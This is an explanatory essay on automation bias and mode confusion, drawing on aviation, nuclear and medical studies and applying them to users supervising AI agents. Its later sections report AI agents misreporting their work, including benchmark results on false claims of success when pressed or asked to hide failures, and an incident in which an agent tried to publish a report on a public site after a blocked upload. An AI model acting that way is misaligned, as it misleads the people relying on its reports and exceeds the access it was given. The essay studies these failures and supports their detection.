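The 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, traces both problems to people giving less attention to whatever a machine already covers. A student who isn't looking at the gauge won't see it go red when the aid is silent, or see that it is still in the safe zone when the aid wrongly recommends pressing the button.

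Skitka's report raises a second possible cause of commission errors, which is that people look at the other evidence but give it less weight than the machine's message. Putting the evidence next to the message could help someone who never looked at it, but would do little for someone who looked and discounted it. The 1999 results also only partly fit the attention account. If the aid had freed the students' attention, they should have steered better with it, but they did not.

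Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals, and that training and instructions cannot prevent it. A second experiment in Skitka's report mostly supports these conclusions. In it, 144 students did the same task, either alone or in pairs. Some were told that they could verify the aid's instructions, some were told that they must, and some were taught about omission and commission errors and how to avoid both. Half of the students also saw the word "Verify" with every instruction.

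Only the lesson about the two errors had a measurable effect. Students who received it averaged 2.59 commission errors out of a possible six, compared with 3.84 after the ordinary training, but they made as many omission errors as everyone else. Having a partner made no detectable difference, although the partner also had multiplication problems to work through and so could not watch the gauges all the time.

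It makes sense that the lesson reduced only one kind of error. A wrong instruction can remind a trained person to look at the gauge. When the aid gives no instruction, nothing prompts them to look, so they have to keep checking throughout. Similarly, a bookkeeper could learn to check every sentence in an agent's report and still not think of 14 invoices that the report leaves out.

Mosier and colleagues also held some of their pilots accountable, but this made no significant difference. Pilots who felt accountable double-checked more, regardless of what the researchers had told them. Feeling responsible may make people more careful, or careful people may be more likely to feel responsible.

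Alberdi et al. (2009) object to the word "over-reliance" because it can misdescribe why people make these errors, leading organisations to respond with training or new procedures that address only some of the causes. Aviation Today describes a different kind of cause, self-doubt. Pilots who have not been following events closely may suspect that they have missed something before they suspect the computer. The user of an agent is usually in that position, because only the agent has been through the invoices.

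### Doctors and AI advice

More recent experiments have tested how doctors respond to AI advice. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) calls a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. Each image came with a rating that the radiologists believed an AI system had produced, but the researchers had made it up. The first ten ratings were correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

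Wrong suggested ratings made radiologists less accurate at every level of experience, though the most experienced were affected least. The share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% for inexperienced radiologists, from 81.3% to 24.8% for moderately experienced ones, and from 82.3% to 45.5% for very experienced ones.

The higher figures come from images with correct suggestions, which probably helped the radiologists. The gap is therefore larger than the harm the wrong suggestions did, compared with how the radiologists would have judged the images unaided. Sánchez adds that real systems make errors much less often than the one in the study, and that no patient's care depended on the ratings.

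Doctors also make omission errors. In a 2026 study that Sánchez reviews, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The study was small and deliberately included a high number of AI errors, but the pattern is the same as with Skitka's students.

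The effect may last after the aid is gone. In the three months before their clinics introduced AI detection, nineteen experienced endoscopists in Poland found adenomas, growths that can turn into bowel cancer, in 28.4% of their colonoscopies. In the three months after, they found adenomas in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without AI. A before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, such as a change in patients, but a loss of skill would be consistent with Bainbridge's argument about plant operators.

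Some of this happens with human advice too. In another experiment, doctors given the same wrong advice did about equally badly whether it was labelled as coming from an AI system or a human expert.

The main evidence on advice written by a language model is a trial in Pakistan, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025). All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases.

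Physicians with an error-free set of recommendations averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those with a flawed set averaged 73.3%. The difference was 14 points after statistical adjustment. Their first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with the error-free set and 76.1% with the flawed one.

These averages probably understate the effect on anyone who read a wrong recommendation. NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research, reports that only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, and half of the recommendations in the flawed set were sound. However, the comparison is again between wrong and right advice, so some of the gap comes from the benefit of good advice. Sánchez notes that the trial also had no group without the AI course. The trial therefore shows that trained physicians can be misled, but not how much the training protected them.

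People may not realise when a confident report has replaced their own checking. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), second-year medical students could not reliably distinguish helpful from harmful AI influence.

### Trials that found little or no effect

To find out how much harm wrong advice does, researchers need to know how often people would have made the same mistake without it. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) measured this directly in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant produced suggestions in every consultation, but the doctors saw them only in a randomly chosen subset.

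When the suggestion was wrong and visible, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it 55.8% of the time. When the wrong suggestion was hidden, the first diagnosis still matched it 38.8% of the time. So around two-thirds of the matches that looked like obedience would have happened anyway, because the cases were hard and doctors and software made similar mistakes. The remaining 17 points could be due to chance (*P* = 0.09), but with only 13 doctors the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The assistant helped overall, raising the share of consultations in which the correct diagnosis was among the doctor's top three from 62.3% to 74.6%. At least one author is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

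*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial of AI advice, with 111 specialists and 2,069 real patients at two Chinese hospitals. For two-thirds of the patients, a chatbot took the medical history and wrote a report with preliminary diagnoses, which the specialist read just before the consultation. Specialists spent about 15 seconds on each report. Consultations were 29% shorter when the patient had used the chatbot alone than when there was no report.

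If the specialists had been copying the chatbot, their clinical notes should have differed from notes on patients without a report. A classifier did little better than chance at telling the two apart, and the researchers found no significant difference in diagnoses, tests ordered or treatment plans.

This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but a comparison of notes could easily miss a doctor who occasionally accepts a wrong diagnosis. Tao and colleagues planted no errors, so they could not measure what happened when the chatbot was wrong. Every specialist also met the patient afterward, which gave them an independent source of evidence. A bookkeeper has no such source unless they open the log or the database.

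Breast screening offers a test of omission errors outside the laboratory. In a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 when two radiologists read the scans as usual. If radiologists had begun to overlook the cancers that the AI missed, more cancers should have turned up between screening rounds. The rate of such cancers was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without, so any errors of this kind were too few to outweigh the benefit.

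Doctors can also ignore good advice. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 physicians difficult written cases, and half of them also had access to GPT-4. The physicians with GPT-4 scored 76% and the others 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so physicians who copied its answers would have done much better.

These physicians had to write their own questions to the model, and Goh and colleagues suggest that poor questions may be one reason they gained so little. Participants in the Pakistani trial received recommendations that were already written, as readers of an agent's report do, so that trial seems the closer comparison.

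### Does fluent or confident wording matter?

Many writers worry that language models' fluent writing makes automation bias worse. Sánchez finds this plausible but found no study of doctors that tested it directly. *Large language models in emergency medicine education*, another review, cites viewpoint and survey papers for the warning that fluent output encourages people to accept it too soon.

NEJM Clinician uses the phrase "fluency trap" in its account of the Pakistani trial, but the trial did not test the effect of fluency. Both groups read fluent recommendations, and the groups differed in whether those recommendations were correct. Automation bias can occur without fluent prose, since Skitka's students followed short instructions and the radiologists followed a bare rating. To find out whether fluency adds to the bias, researchers would have to give people the same wrong answer in different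 wordings, for example one confident and one hesitant.

*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes research on how people use a language model's explanations. Physicians tended to use an explanation to check their own thinking, while laypeople were more likely to adopt it as their own. But both groups deferred more when they saw the AI's recommendation before forming a view, and explanations that came first had a particularly strong effect on physicians.

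Someone who reads an agent's report nearly always sees its answer before forming their own. For example, a bookkeeper who delegated a reconciliation to avoid doing it themselves has no independent estimate of how many invoices should fail to match.

Confident wording would be useful if agents wrote less confidently when they were wrong. But "I checked all 200" reads the same whether or not it is true. If a polished report still makes readers less suspicious, they may skip checks that are worth making. When one run in 20 hides a gap, the five-minute log search saves the firm an average of $6 more than it costs. If the report persuades a bookkeeper that only one run in 100 hides a gap, the bookkeeper will skip the search, which is sensible at that rate, and the firm will lose an average of $6 per run.

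Telling readers how reliable each piece of advice is might help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) tested a similar nudge on 72 physicians.

### A wrong answer and a wrong "done"

The participants in these experiments had to respond to the advice they received by pressing a button, rating an image or writing down a diagnosis, so they had at least one moment to compare the advice with the evidence. A message that the reconciliation is complete requires no response. The user can close it and start on something else, and a false report goes undetected if the user does nothing.

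The bookkeeper also has less evidence at hand than the physicians in Pakistan, who had about 12 minutes per case and the facts in front of them. The agent's final message contains nothing that could confirm or refute its claim to have checked 200 invoices, so to verify the claim the bookkeeper has to open the log or repeat the lookups.

Sánchez suggests that AI has helped most where its output is easy to check. A radiologist can check a flagged spot on a mammogram by looking at it, but checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. If this hypothesis is right, a long agent report is among the harder cases, because checking all of it by hand means doing the work that the user delegated.

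Spot checks rarely expose a skipped invoice, and they are also a poor test of the agent's claim that it checked all 200. The bookkeeper can open invoice 31 and see whether it matches its purchase order, but that doesn't show whether the agent checked it.

If the agent doesn't mention the 14 timeouts, the bookkeeper makes an omission error. A bookkeeper who approves the invoices because the agent claimed to have checked all 200 makes something close to a commission error, but without seeing any contrary evidence. Skitka's training reduced commission errors among students who could see a gauge that contradicted the aid. It might help much less when someone sees only the report.

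The rates in these experiments are a poor guide to how many users would accept a false report. The aids were wrong on 12 of 100 events, 12 of 40 mammograms and three of six cases. A good agent may be wrong far less often, and people who have seen few errors check less, which would make them more likely to accept a false report. But bookkeepers, unlike students in a simulator, have their own firm's money at stake, and they may know their suppliers well enough to notice that something is missing.

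An agent's report that a task is done is, in one respect, easier to check than a diagnosis. Doctors can disagree about a difficult case for weeks, but whether 200 lookups returned 200 purchase orders has a definite answer. The bookkeeper could find it in the log in about five minutes, without redoing any matching, but would first have to think to check. Similarly, most of the programmers who missed silent defects never tested for the particular problem.

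## Do people know which mode the system is in?

People often do not know which mode a system is in, even when they are trained professionals with the mode on a display in front of them. In one simulator study, airline pilots did not look at about a third of the mode changes within 20 seconds, and some who did look at a wrong mode did not correct it.

This can mislead even a bookkeeper who checks the agent's work. The bookkeeper might search the log and confirm that all 200 lookups returned a purchase order, without realising that the last 60 came from last month's exported file.

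### How modes multiply

The best-known account of mode problems in cockpits is in Sarter and Woods's *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (1993), a NASA report that includes a draft of their 1995 paper on the subject. Early cockpit automation had few modes, showed them in one place, and gave quick feedback when a pilot chose the wrong one. The mode changed only on the pilot's command, so a mode error could happen only when the pilot did something.

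Later cockpits gave pilots at least five ways to change altitude and spread the mode indications over several displays. The automation could also change mode without a command, for example when the aircraft reached an altitude the pilot had entered earlier, or to keep the aircraft out of an unsafe condition. Pilots could therefore now get into trouble by doing nothing. Because the automation could fly alone for long stretches, a wrong setting might have no visible effect for a long time.

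The same action could also have different effects at different moments. On the Airbus A320, selecting a lower altitude within 200 feet of the previous target put the aircraft into a mode called "open descent", in which the engines idled and the autopilot maintained speed by pointing the nose down. Sarter and Woods say this contributed to a crash at Bangalore in 1990. The pilot probably didn't know the aircraft was within those 200 feet, and so had no reason to expect a mode change. The crew discovered the change ten seconds before impact, too late for the engines to speed up from idle and prevent the crash.

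Sarter and Woods use "mode awareness" to mean the ability to track what the automation is doing and anticipate what it will do next. Cockpit displays support only part of this because they name the active mode, but the pilot has to work out what it implies.

In the study, 20 pilots flew a simulated trip with events designed to expose wrong beliefs about the automation. During an aborted take-off, the autothrottle, which sets engine power automatically, was still controlling thrust, but 65% of the pilots did not realise this and so did not switch it off. About 15% of those pilots could describe the settings correctly afterwards, so they had the knowledge but did not use it in time. Only four of the 20 managed the automation entirely correctly, and one of the four was just following standard procedure.

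Several pilots also entered a new target without activating a mode to pursue it, and were surprised when the aircraft carried on as before. Sarter and Woods think these pilots were treating the automation like a human colleague, who would understand that they wanted to fly to the new target. Users have more reason to expect this of an AI agent, because it takes instructions in ordinary language and usually does pick up what they imply. A bookkeeper might tell an agent to use the new price list without realising that it is in planning mode and has only added the instruction to a plan that nobody has approved.

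### The same digits for an angle and a rate

On 20 January 1992, an Air Inter A320 was approaching Strasbourg at night in poor visibility. Its pilots could set the descent as an angle or as a rate in feet per minute. The two settings shared a knob and a display window, and a push-button switched between them. The window showed two digits in either mode, so "-33" could mean 3.3 degrees or 3,300 feet per minute.

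The approach called for a descent of roughly 3.3 degrees, or about 800 feet per minute. The aircraft descended at about 3,300 feet per minute and hit Mont Sainte-Odile at 2,620 feet, where it should have been at about 4,300. According to Flight International, 87 of the 96 people aboard died.

The French Ministry of Transport and Tourism's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993) did not establish for certain how the crew set that rate, according to RVS's *The Air Inter A320 Accident near Strasbourg*. A mix-up between the two modes was one possibility. The Commission of Investigation concluded that the control's design encouraged such mix-ups and that the symbols on the pilots' main display gave them a poor chance of catching one. It recommended showing the target value on that display, and a later modification showed the rate in four digits.

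A ground proximity warning system might have alerted the crew, but the aircraft did not have one. The regulator did not require it, and Flight International reports that Air Inter had chosen not to fit it because it gave many false alarms. Without the system, the pilots could not learn which of its warnings to answer slowly, as nurses and controllers can with their alarms.

Three years later, Johnson and Pritchett tested whether pilots would notice the suspected mix-up (*Experimental Study of Vertical Flight Path Mode Awareness*, 1995). Twelve airline pilots flew landing approaches in a simulator at MIT and asked an experimenter acting as co-pilot to set the descent angle. On the fourth approach, the experimenter selected the descent rate instead, so the aircraft descended at 3,200 feet per minute rather than at 3.2 degrees.

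| What the pilot did | Pilots |
|---|---|
| Noticed at once and had the mode corrected | 1 |
| Took over by hand after losing about 1,500 feet | 1 |
| Took over by hand about 500 feet above the ground, probably too late | 6 |
| Did not act before the simulated aircraft hit the ground | 4 |

All twelve pilots saw that something was wrong. They remarked on the steep descent, and most on the rising speed, but only one worked out that the mode was the cause. Some asked for a slightly shallower angle or for speed brakes, which would have been reasonable in the mode they thought the aircraft was in. Two noticed the letters identifying the mode, but only after taking over.

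The pilots were new to this control panel, and the briefing had directed their attention to spotting the runway. Johnson and Pritchett acknowledge that trained pilots would probably have recognised the mode sooner and that two people checking each other would have helped, but nobody checked what the "co-pilot" had selected.

The bookkeeper has an even harder job, because a wrong mode may have no visible signs. A steep descent shows up on several instruments, but a list of matching invoices looks the same whether the agent used today's purchase orders or last month's.

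### An automatic throttle that stopped controlling speed

Asiana Flight 214 crashed while landing at San Francisco on 6 July 2013, killing three passengers. The Boeing 777 was too high, so the pilot chose an autopilot mode to bring it down faster. But the altitude set on the panel was higher than the aircraft's, so the autopilot began a climb. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle.

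Pulling back the levers had the side effect of switching the autothrottle to a mode called HOLD, in which it does not control airspeed, according to the aviation safety reference SKYbrary (*B772, San Francisco CA USA, 2013*). None of the three pilots in the cockpit noted the change. The pilot pointed the nose down to descend, and the aircraft later became too low and too slow to reach the runway.

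The NTSB listed the "unintended deactivation of automatic airspeed control" among the probable causes, along with poor monitoring of airspeed and a late decision to abandon the landing. It also found that the automation's complexity contributed to the crash, and that Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training had not described the automation adequately.

Asiana accepted that its crew should have watched the speed. But GBH's *NTSB* (2014), a news report from a US public broadcaster, reports that the airline also thought the pilots had reasonably expected the autothrottle to keep the aircraft fast enough. The airline believed the system should have kept controlling speed after the pilot put it in HOLD.

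These positions are compatible. Pilots should watch airspeed whatever the automation is doing, because it is one of the most important readings in a cockpit. But the word "HOLD" gives them little warning, since it could easily suggest that the autothrottle is holding the speed.

### Looking at a mode without understanding it

Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens (2007) tracked pilots' eye movements to see where they looked when modes changed. *What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000) describes the set-up. Ten captains and ten first officers, all professional Boeing 747-400 pilots, each flew a one-hour simulated flight from San Francisco to Los Angeles. They used real airline checklists and took instructions from an air traffic controller, while an experimenter filled the other seat.

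The researchers counted how often a pilot failed to look at a new mode within 20 seconds:

| Kind of mode change | Not looked at within 20 seconds |
|---|---|
| The pilot made the change | 34% |
| The automation made a change that the pilot could expect | 31% |
| The automation made a change that was less expected | 40% |

Pilots checked unexpected changes least often, but only by a few points. They also often failed to check changes they had made themselves, perhaps because they thought they already knew the result. The experimenter's wrong selection in the MIT study shows how that assumption can be wrong, and a pilot's own slip might make it wrong too.

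Three times during each flight, the researchers also made the display show the wrong mode for that stage and left it there for several minutes. About half of the pilots looked at it each time. In those 31 cases, only one pilot called out the mode as wrong. Some of the others may have noticed the error but said nothing because they took it for a simulator fault.

Another test is more convincing because it affected the flight. Before the descent into Los Angeles, the automation was in a mode that would keep the aircraft level past the point where it should start down. Only four of the 20 pilots made sure it was in the right mode. Mumaw and Billman, in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness*, report that nine of the other 16 looked at the wrong mode and did nothing. Many of the pilots whose aircraft failed to descend were surprised.

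The pilots who looked and did nothing either didn't take in the letters or didn't know what they implied. Mumaw and Billman therefore warn against treating a glance as proof of awareness. A pilot has to see the mode, understand how it will affect the flight, and act, and can fail at any step. Making the letters larger or brighter would help only with seeing the mode.

An agent's log has the same weakness. A line such as "source: orders_export_april" is accurate and easy to find, but the bookkeeper has to infer that any order entered since the end of April will appear to be missing. Someone who knows the accounting system well might work that out immediately, but a new colleague might not.

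### A light that showed the order, not the valve

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania opened to reduce the pressure in the reactor's cooling system. It should have closed within seconds but stuck open. A light on the control panel went out, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed.

The light was connected to the electrical signal that controlled the valve, so when it went out, it showed only that the signal to hold the valve open had stopped. Nothing on the panel directly showed the valve's position. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours before someone closed a second valve further along the pipe, and by then the reactor's core had suffered severe damage.

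Other evidence was available. The pipe leading from the valve was hot, as it would be if steam were passing through. But the valve had been leaking before the accident, so the operators were used to high temperatures there.

The light worked as designed. The trouble came from reading a command as a state. A command is an instruction sent by a person or a machine, and a state is the condition of the equipment afterwards. The two usually agree, so it is easy to forget that they are different things.

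Agents have the same problem whenever they change something. Suppose the bookkeeper asks the agent to correct the nine mismatched invoices in the ledger. The agent could stop at any of these points and report that it had made the corrections:

| What the agent did | What it can accurately report | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sent the update | "Update sent" | The ledger may never have received it |
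| Received "accepted" in reply | "The ledger accepted the update" | The update may be waiting in a queue, and the ledger may still reject it |
| Opened the ledger entry again and found the new amount | "Update saved and read back" | Someone may change the entry later |

"I corrected nine invoices" would be a reasonable summary of only the last row. For the first two rows, it would go further than the agent's records support, even though every call in the log succeeded.

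Reading back nine entries would add only nine calls to a run that already has more than 200. The agent has to read from the ledger itself, because its own working copy will show the amount it has just written there. The *Royal Majesty*'s officers made a similar mistake when they checked their course against the receiver that had failed. Reading back matters even more for payments, where a timeout leaves the outcome unknown.

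### Modes that an agent's user might misjudge

The bookkeeper could be wrong about several things besides the ledger:

| Mode | What the bookkeeper believes | What happens instead |
|---|---|---|
| Planning or acting | The agent is only drafting corrections | It posts them to the ledger |
| Asking or proceeding | The agent will ask before it pays anyone | It pays a supplier twice without a question |
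| Live or cached data | The agent is matching against today's orders | It uses an old export, and recent orders appear to be missing |
| Main tool or fallback | Order amounts come from the database | After a timeout, the agent takes them from old emails, including quotes that later changed |
| One agent or several | The agent that received the instruction to skip one supplier is doing all the work | It has passed some invoices to other agents without passing on the instruction |

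Users often choose between planning and acting, or between asking and proceeding, when they start a task. The other mode changes are more likely to happen during a run, and they can combine. For example, a fallback may also use cached data. Mistakes can also go the other way, as when a bookkeeper who thinks the agent is acting comes back after lunch to find a plan awaiting approval.

A fallback can change who has access to the data as well as its quality. In an incident that Anthropic describes from its own offices, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The automated check blocked this and asked the user what to do. The agent might count both actions as "uploading the report", so if the second had gone through, a message that the upload had succeeded after a retry would have hidden what mattered most to the user,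 that the report was now public.

Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, also has a documented switch between proceeding and asking. In its auto mode, a second model reviews the agent's actions. If that model blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, and the agent cannot make progress, the tool returns to manual approval. This is sensible, because repeated blocks suggest that a person should take a look.

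A developer who starts a long task and goes home may find in the morning that the agent stopped after 20 minutes to wait for an answer. Developers at their desks may approve the new prompts as readily as any others, though a prompt that follows three blocked actions is probably more likely to need careful reading than one at the start of an ordinary session.

Anthropic does not report how often auto mode returns to manual approval. At Gusto, a payroll software company that uses auto mode, about 10% of sessions include at least one blocked action, so three blocks in a row should be rarer.

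Which permission rules apply also depends on the mode. As of June 2026, about 48% of active users of the command-line version had written rules that let almost any command run without a prompt. Auto mode suspends these broad rules so that the second model still reviews the commands, and they apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode. The settings file doesn't change, so a user who reads it to see what the agent may do will get the wrong answer in auto mode.

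Sometimes the starting mode changes too. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions for most individual and team subscribers. Users who had set their own default kept it, and others received a notice. Someone who dismissed the notice without reading it could have typed the same instruction on two consecutive days and been asked for permission only on the first.

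### People using agents for the first time

Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026), in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, watched 31 people use two commercial agents, Manus and OpenAI's Operator. Most participants used chatbots often, but none had used an agent. Each did two simple tasks, such as planning a holiday or making slides, while thinking aloud.

Fourteen of the 31 users ran into at least one operational error, such as a website blocking the agent as a suspected bot. Operator usually froze without showing an error message, so users had little way to tell whether it was stuck or slow. Many did not notice that anything had gone wrong, and others blamed the website, their computer's security settings or themselves. "I didn't realize it was failing," one said.

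The clearest mode confusion was about who was supposed to be working. When Operator needed a user to sign in to Google Slides, it asked them to click "Take Over". Users were meant to sign in and then hand control back, but some thought Operator wanted them to make the slides themselves. One complained, "I'm giving you a job, and you're throwing the job back at me". The Asiana pilots had the reverse problem, expecting the automation to do a job it had handed back to them.

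Some users did not know whether they could send another message while the agent was working, or whether this would make it lose its progress. Others gave the agent only the first step of a task, intending to supply the rest later, and the agent treated that step as the whole job. Progress logs did not solve the problem, because users found the important events hard to pick out from pages of text in the same format.

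The participants were beginners, and Shome and colleagues chose tasks that they knew the agents could do. Experience might clear up some of the confusion, such as what "Take Over" means. It might help less when the data source changes and the finished work doesn't show it. Even pilots were trained only in the basics of the automation, according to a 2000 talk by Mumaw, and had to learn the rest on the job with little feedback and no teacher.

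A bookkeeper has more time than a pilot and, unlike a pilot with an autopilot, can ask the agent in ordinary language which file it is using. But the bookkeeper has to suspect a problem before asking, and the answer comes from the same agent that left the change out of its report.

### Hiding the screen and asking

Shome and colleagues looked for usability problems, and Anthropic measured safety. Neither measured what users believed about the agent's mode at a given moment, so applying the pilots' results to agent users still relies on the two groups' conditions being similar. An experiment could test directly whether the results apply.

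Mumaw and Billman describe a method for testing pilots in which the researcher briefly hides the display and asks what it showed. They regard a correct action as stronger evidence than a correct answer, because to act correctly the pilot must have noticed the information and understood it. An experiment with bookkeepers could measure both answers and actions.

Each bookkeeper would supervise an invoice agent while doing other work. In half the runs, the agent would switch from the live database to an old export partway through. Some bookkeepers would have only the log, some would also see a label with the file's name, and some would see a sentence such as "Using the April export; orders entered since then will appear to be missing."

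The agent would then report that five invoices had no purchase order. After a switch, those orders would exist in the live database, but in runs without a switch they would be missing from it too. The researchers would record whether the bookkeeper checked the live database before contacting the suppliers. A bookkeeper who understood the mode should check mainly after a switch, whereas a generally careful one would check in both cases.

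If the sentence helped but the label didn't, the main problem would be understanding, as it seems to have been for the nine pilots who looked at the wrong mode and did nothing. If neither helped, people may not have been reading the notices, which eye tracking could check.

The researchers should wait until then to hide the screen and ask which data the agent was using, when that had changed, and what would happen if the bookkeeper now typed "fix the mismatches". Asking earlier would alert people to what they might otherwise miss. For the same reason, each bookkeeper should take part in only one run.

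## Can a failing system be relied on to report its own failure?

A failing system can be relied on to report its own failure only if the fault doesn't affect the part that does the reporting. Alarm designers usually ensure this with a separate sensor. A smoke detector, for example, has its own sensor and battery, so it still works when the oven fails. An AI agent, however, reports on its own work. In two sets of experiments from 2026, agents often left failures out of their reports or claimed work they had not done. In one set, requiring a fixed report format nearly eliminated false claims of success.

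A separate sensor is not always enough, because the alarm that reads it may still depend on whatever has failed, as happened on two modern airliners.

### A stall warning that stopped during the stall

On 1 June 2009, Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, was cruising when ice crystals blocked its airspeed probes. The aircraft had three sets of probes feeding three computers, so that one bad reading would stand out against two good ones. But ice can block all three sets at about the same time. The computers detected that the speeds disagreed, disconnected the autopilot and switched off some of the protections against a stall. The pilots' screen listed these consequences, but no message stated the cause.

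The pilot at the controls raised the nose. The aircraft climbed, slowed and stalled, meaning that its wings met the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift. Pilots recover from a stall by lowering the nose.

The stall warning used separate sensors that measured the angle of the airflow. These sensors need fast-moving air to give a meaningful reading, so the computers discarded their readings whenever all three measured speeds were below 60 knots, partly to prevent false warnings. The warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, then stopped when the measured speeds fell below that threshold, while the aircraft was still deep in the stall.

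From then on, the warning encouraged the wrong action. When the pilot lowered the nose, the measured speed rose, the angle readings counted as valid again and the warning came back. At least twice, he appears to have reacted by raising the nose, and the warning stopped. The captain, who had been resting, returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected and heard the warning start and stop amid other alarms. The aircraft hit the Atlantic less than five minutes after the disconnection, killing all 228 people aboard.

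The stall warning worked properly for 54 seconds and neither pilot mentioned it, so its design can't explain the whole accident. An altitude alarm had already been sounding for most of the time since the autopilot disconnected, and a brief stall warning at the start may have seemed false. By the time the warning became intermittent, most crews probably could not have recovered. But the case shows how an alarm with its own sensor can still fail in the emergency it exists for, because the emergency caused the system to treat the sensor's readings as invalid.

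### An alert that most aircraft could not display

The Boeing 737 MAX has two sensors that measure its angle of attack, one on each side of the nose. An alert called AOA Disagree was supposed to appear if their readings differed by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds. Comparing two sensors is a good way to detect a fault because neither has to detect its own.

According to the US House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, a software repair stopped the alert from working on more than 80% of the aircraft. In 2015, Boeing noticed that the alert could appear together with a flag that meant there was no valid reading, which made the comparison meaningless. Its supplier changed the software so that the alert appeared only if the display also showed a dial for the angle, an optional extra that fewer than 20% of the aircraft had. Boeing retested the software and confirmed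 that the unwanted alert was gone, but did not notice that most aircraft had lost the alert altogether.

Boeing discovered the mistake in August 2017, three months after airlines started flying the aircraft, and postponed the correction until 2020. It drafted a notice to airlines but never sent it. A year after the discovery, the manual it supplied to Lion Air still described the alert as working.

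On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX with a faulty angle-of-attack sensor crashed, killing 189 people. By then, about 200 MAX aircraft were flying without a working alert to warn pilots when the two sensors disagreed. A second 737 MAX, also without a working version of this alert, crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019 after similar false readings.

Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration maintained that the alert was not critical to safety because it gave pilots supplementary information and required no particular action. That may be true of the final minutes of a flight, but the House Transportation Committee also considered the Lion Air aircraft's last flight before the crash, when the crew, and then the mechanics, could have learned from a working alert that a sensor was faulty.

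On both airliners, the alarm failed because of a condition engineers had added to prevent meaningless alerts. Such conditions are often sensible, given how much damage false alarms do, but they make the absence of an alarm ambiguous. A 737 MAX pilot who saw no alert could not tell whether the sensors agreed or the alert was disabled, and the manual gave the pilot a reason to assume they agreed. Similarly, a bookkeeper whose AI agent reports no problems can't tell from that whether there were none or the agent failed to report them.

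### When a tool fails in front of the agent

Failure-Transparent Agents, a benchmark by Zhu and colleagues, tests whether a model reports a failure that is plainly in the text it has just read. Each of its 100 tasks consists of a user's request and a fixed record of a tool failing. The failures are pages or other sources that could not be retrieved, missing attachments, crashed programs, refused permissions and out-of-date data. The model can only write a reply and cannot retry or pick another tool, so any false statement comes from the reporting and not from earlier choices.

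Six models answered every task twice under each of three sets of instructions, which gave 3,600 replies for people to score. The basic instructions asked for an accurate and helpful answer. Another set also told the model not to claim anything it had not observed, and to disclose what had gone wrong. The strictest set required four fields, which in the invoice run might look like this:

- Status: partly complete.
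- Evidence: the lookup tool returned purchase orders for 186 invoices, and nine of those do not match.
- Limitation: the other 14 lookups timed out, and timed out again on a retry.
- Next action: run the 14 lookups again once the database responds.

| Share of replies that | Basic instructions | Request for openness | Four required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimed a success that had not happened | 22.8% | 9.3% | 0.8% |
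| Contained invented details | 28.3% | 14.3% | 0.8% |
| Were useful to the user | 74.9% | 89.2% | 98.8% |

Asking for openness worked much better with some models than with others. It cut false success from 34% to 3% for Claude Sonnet 5, but only from 26.5% to 20.5% for Nvidia's Nemotron Super 3. With the four fields, no model's rate exceeded 2%. The fields may help because a reply with nothing under "limitation" looks unfinished, but the experiment changed the wording, rules and layout together, so it can't show which mattered.

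The 22.8% is an average over five kinds of request. In a fifth of the tasks, the user made a neutral request. In the others, the user was in a hurry, expected a particular answer, demanded a choice between options or asked the model to hide the failure. Under the basic instructions, 85% of the first three models' replies to forced choices were false successes. Many of their replies to requests for concealment were too, but the rates for the other three kinds were close to zero. Forced choices therefore account for 17 of those models' 28.5 percentage points of false success. A bookkeeper who asks a neutral question right after a single failed lookup would probably get an honest answer, but one who writes "Just tell me yes or no, do they all match?" might not. The tasks also differed between kinds of request, so pressure from the user may not explain all of the difference.

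The benchmark's main gap is that it has no task in which the tool worked. A model that always reported a problem would never falsely claim success. The 0.8% figure therefore doesn't show how often models raise false alarms, which a form with a space for limitations could plausibly encourage.

Suppose that one invoice run in 20 has a real gap and that, with the four fields, the agent reports every one. Suppose it also lists a nonexistent limitation in one of every ten clean runs. In 1,000 runs, the bookkeeper would read about 50 real limitations and 95 false ones, so about a third would be real. In the joystick experiment, people slowed down even though more than half of the alarms were real.

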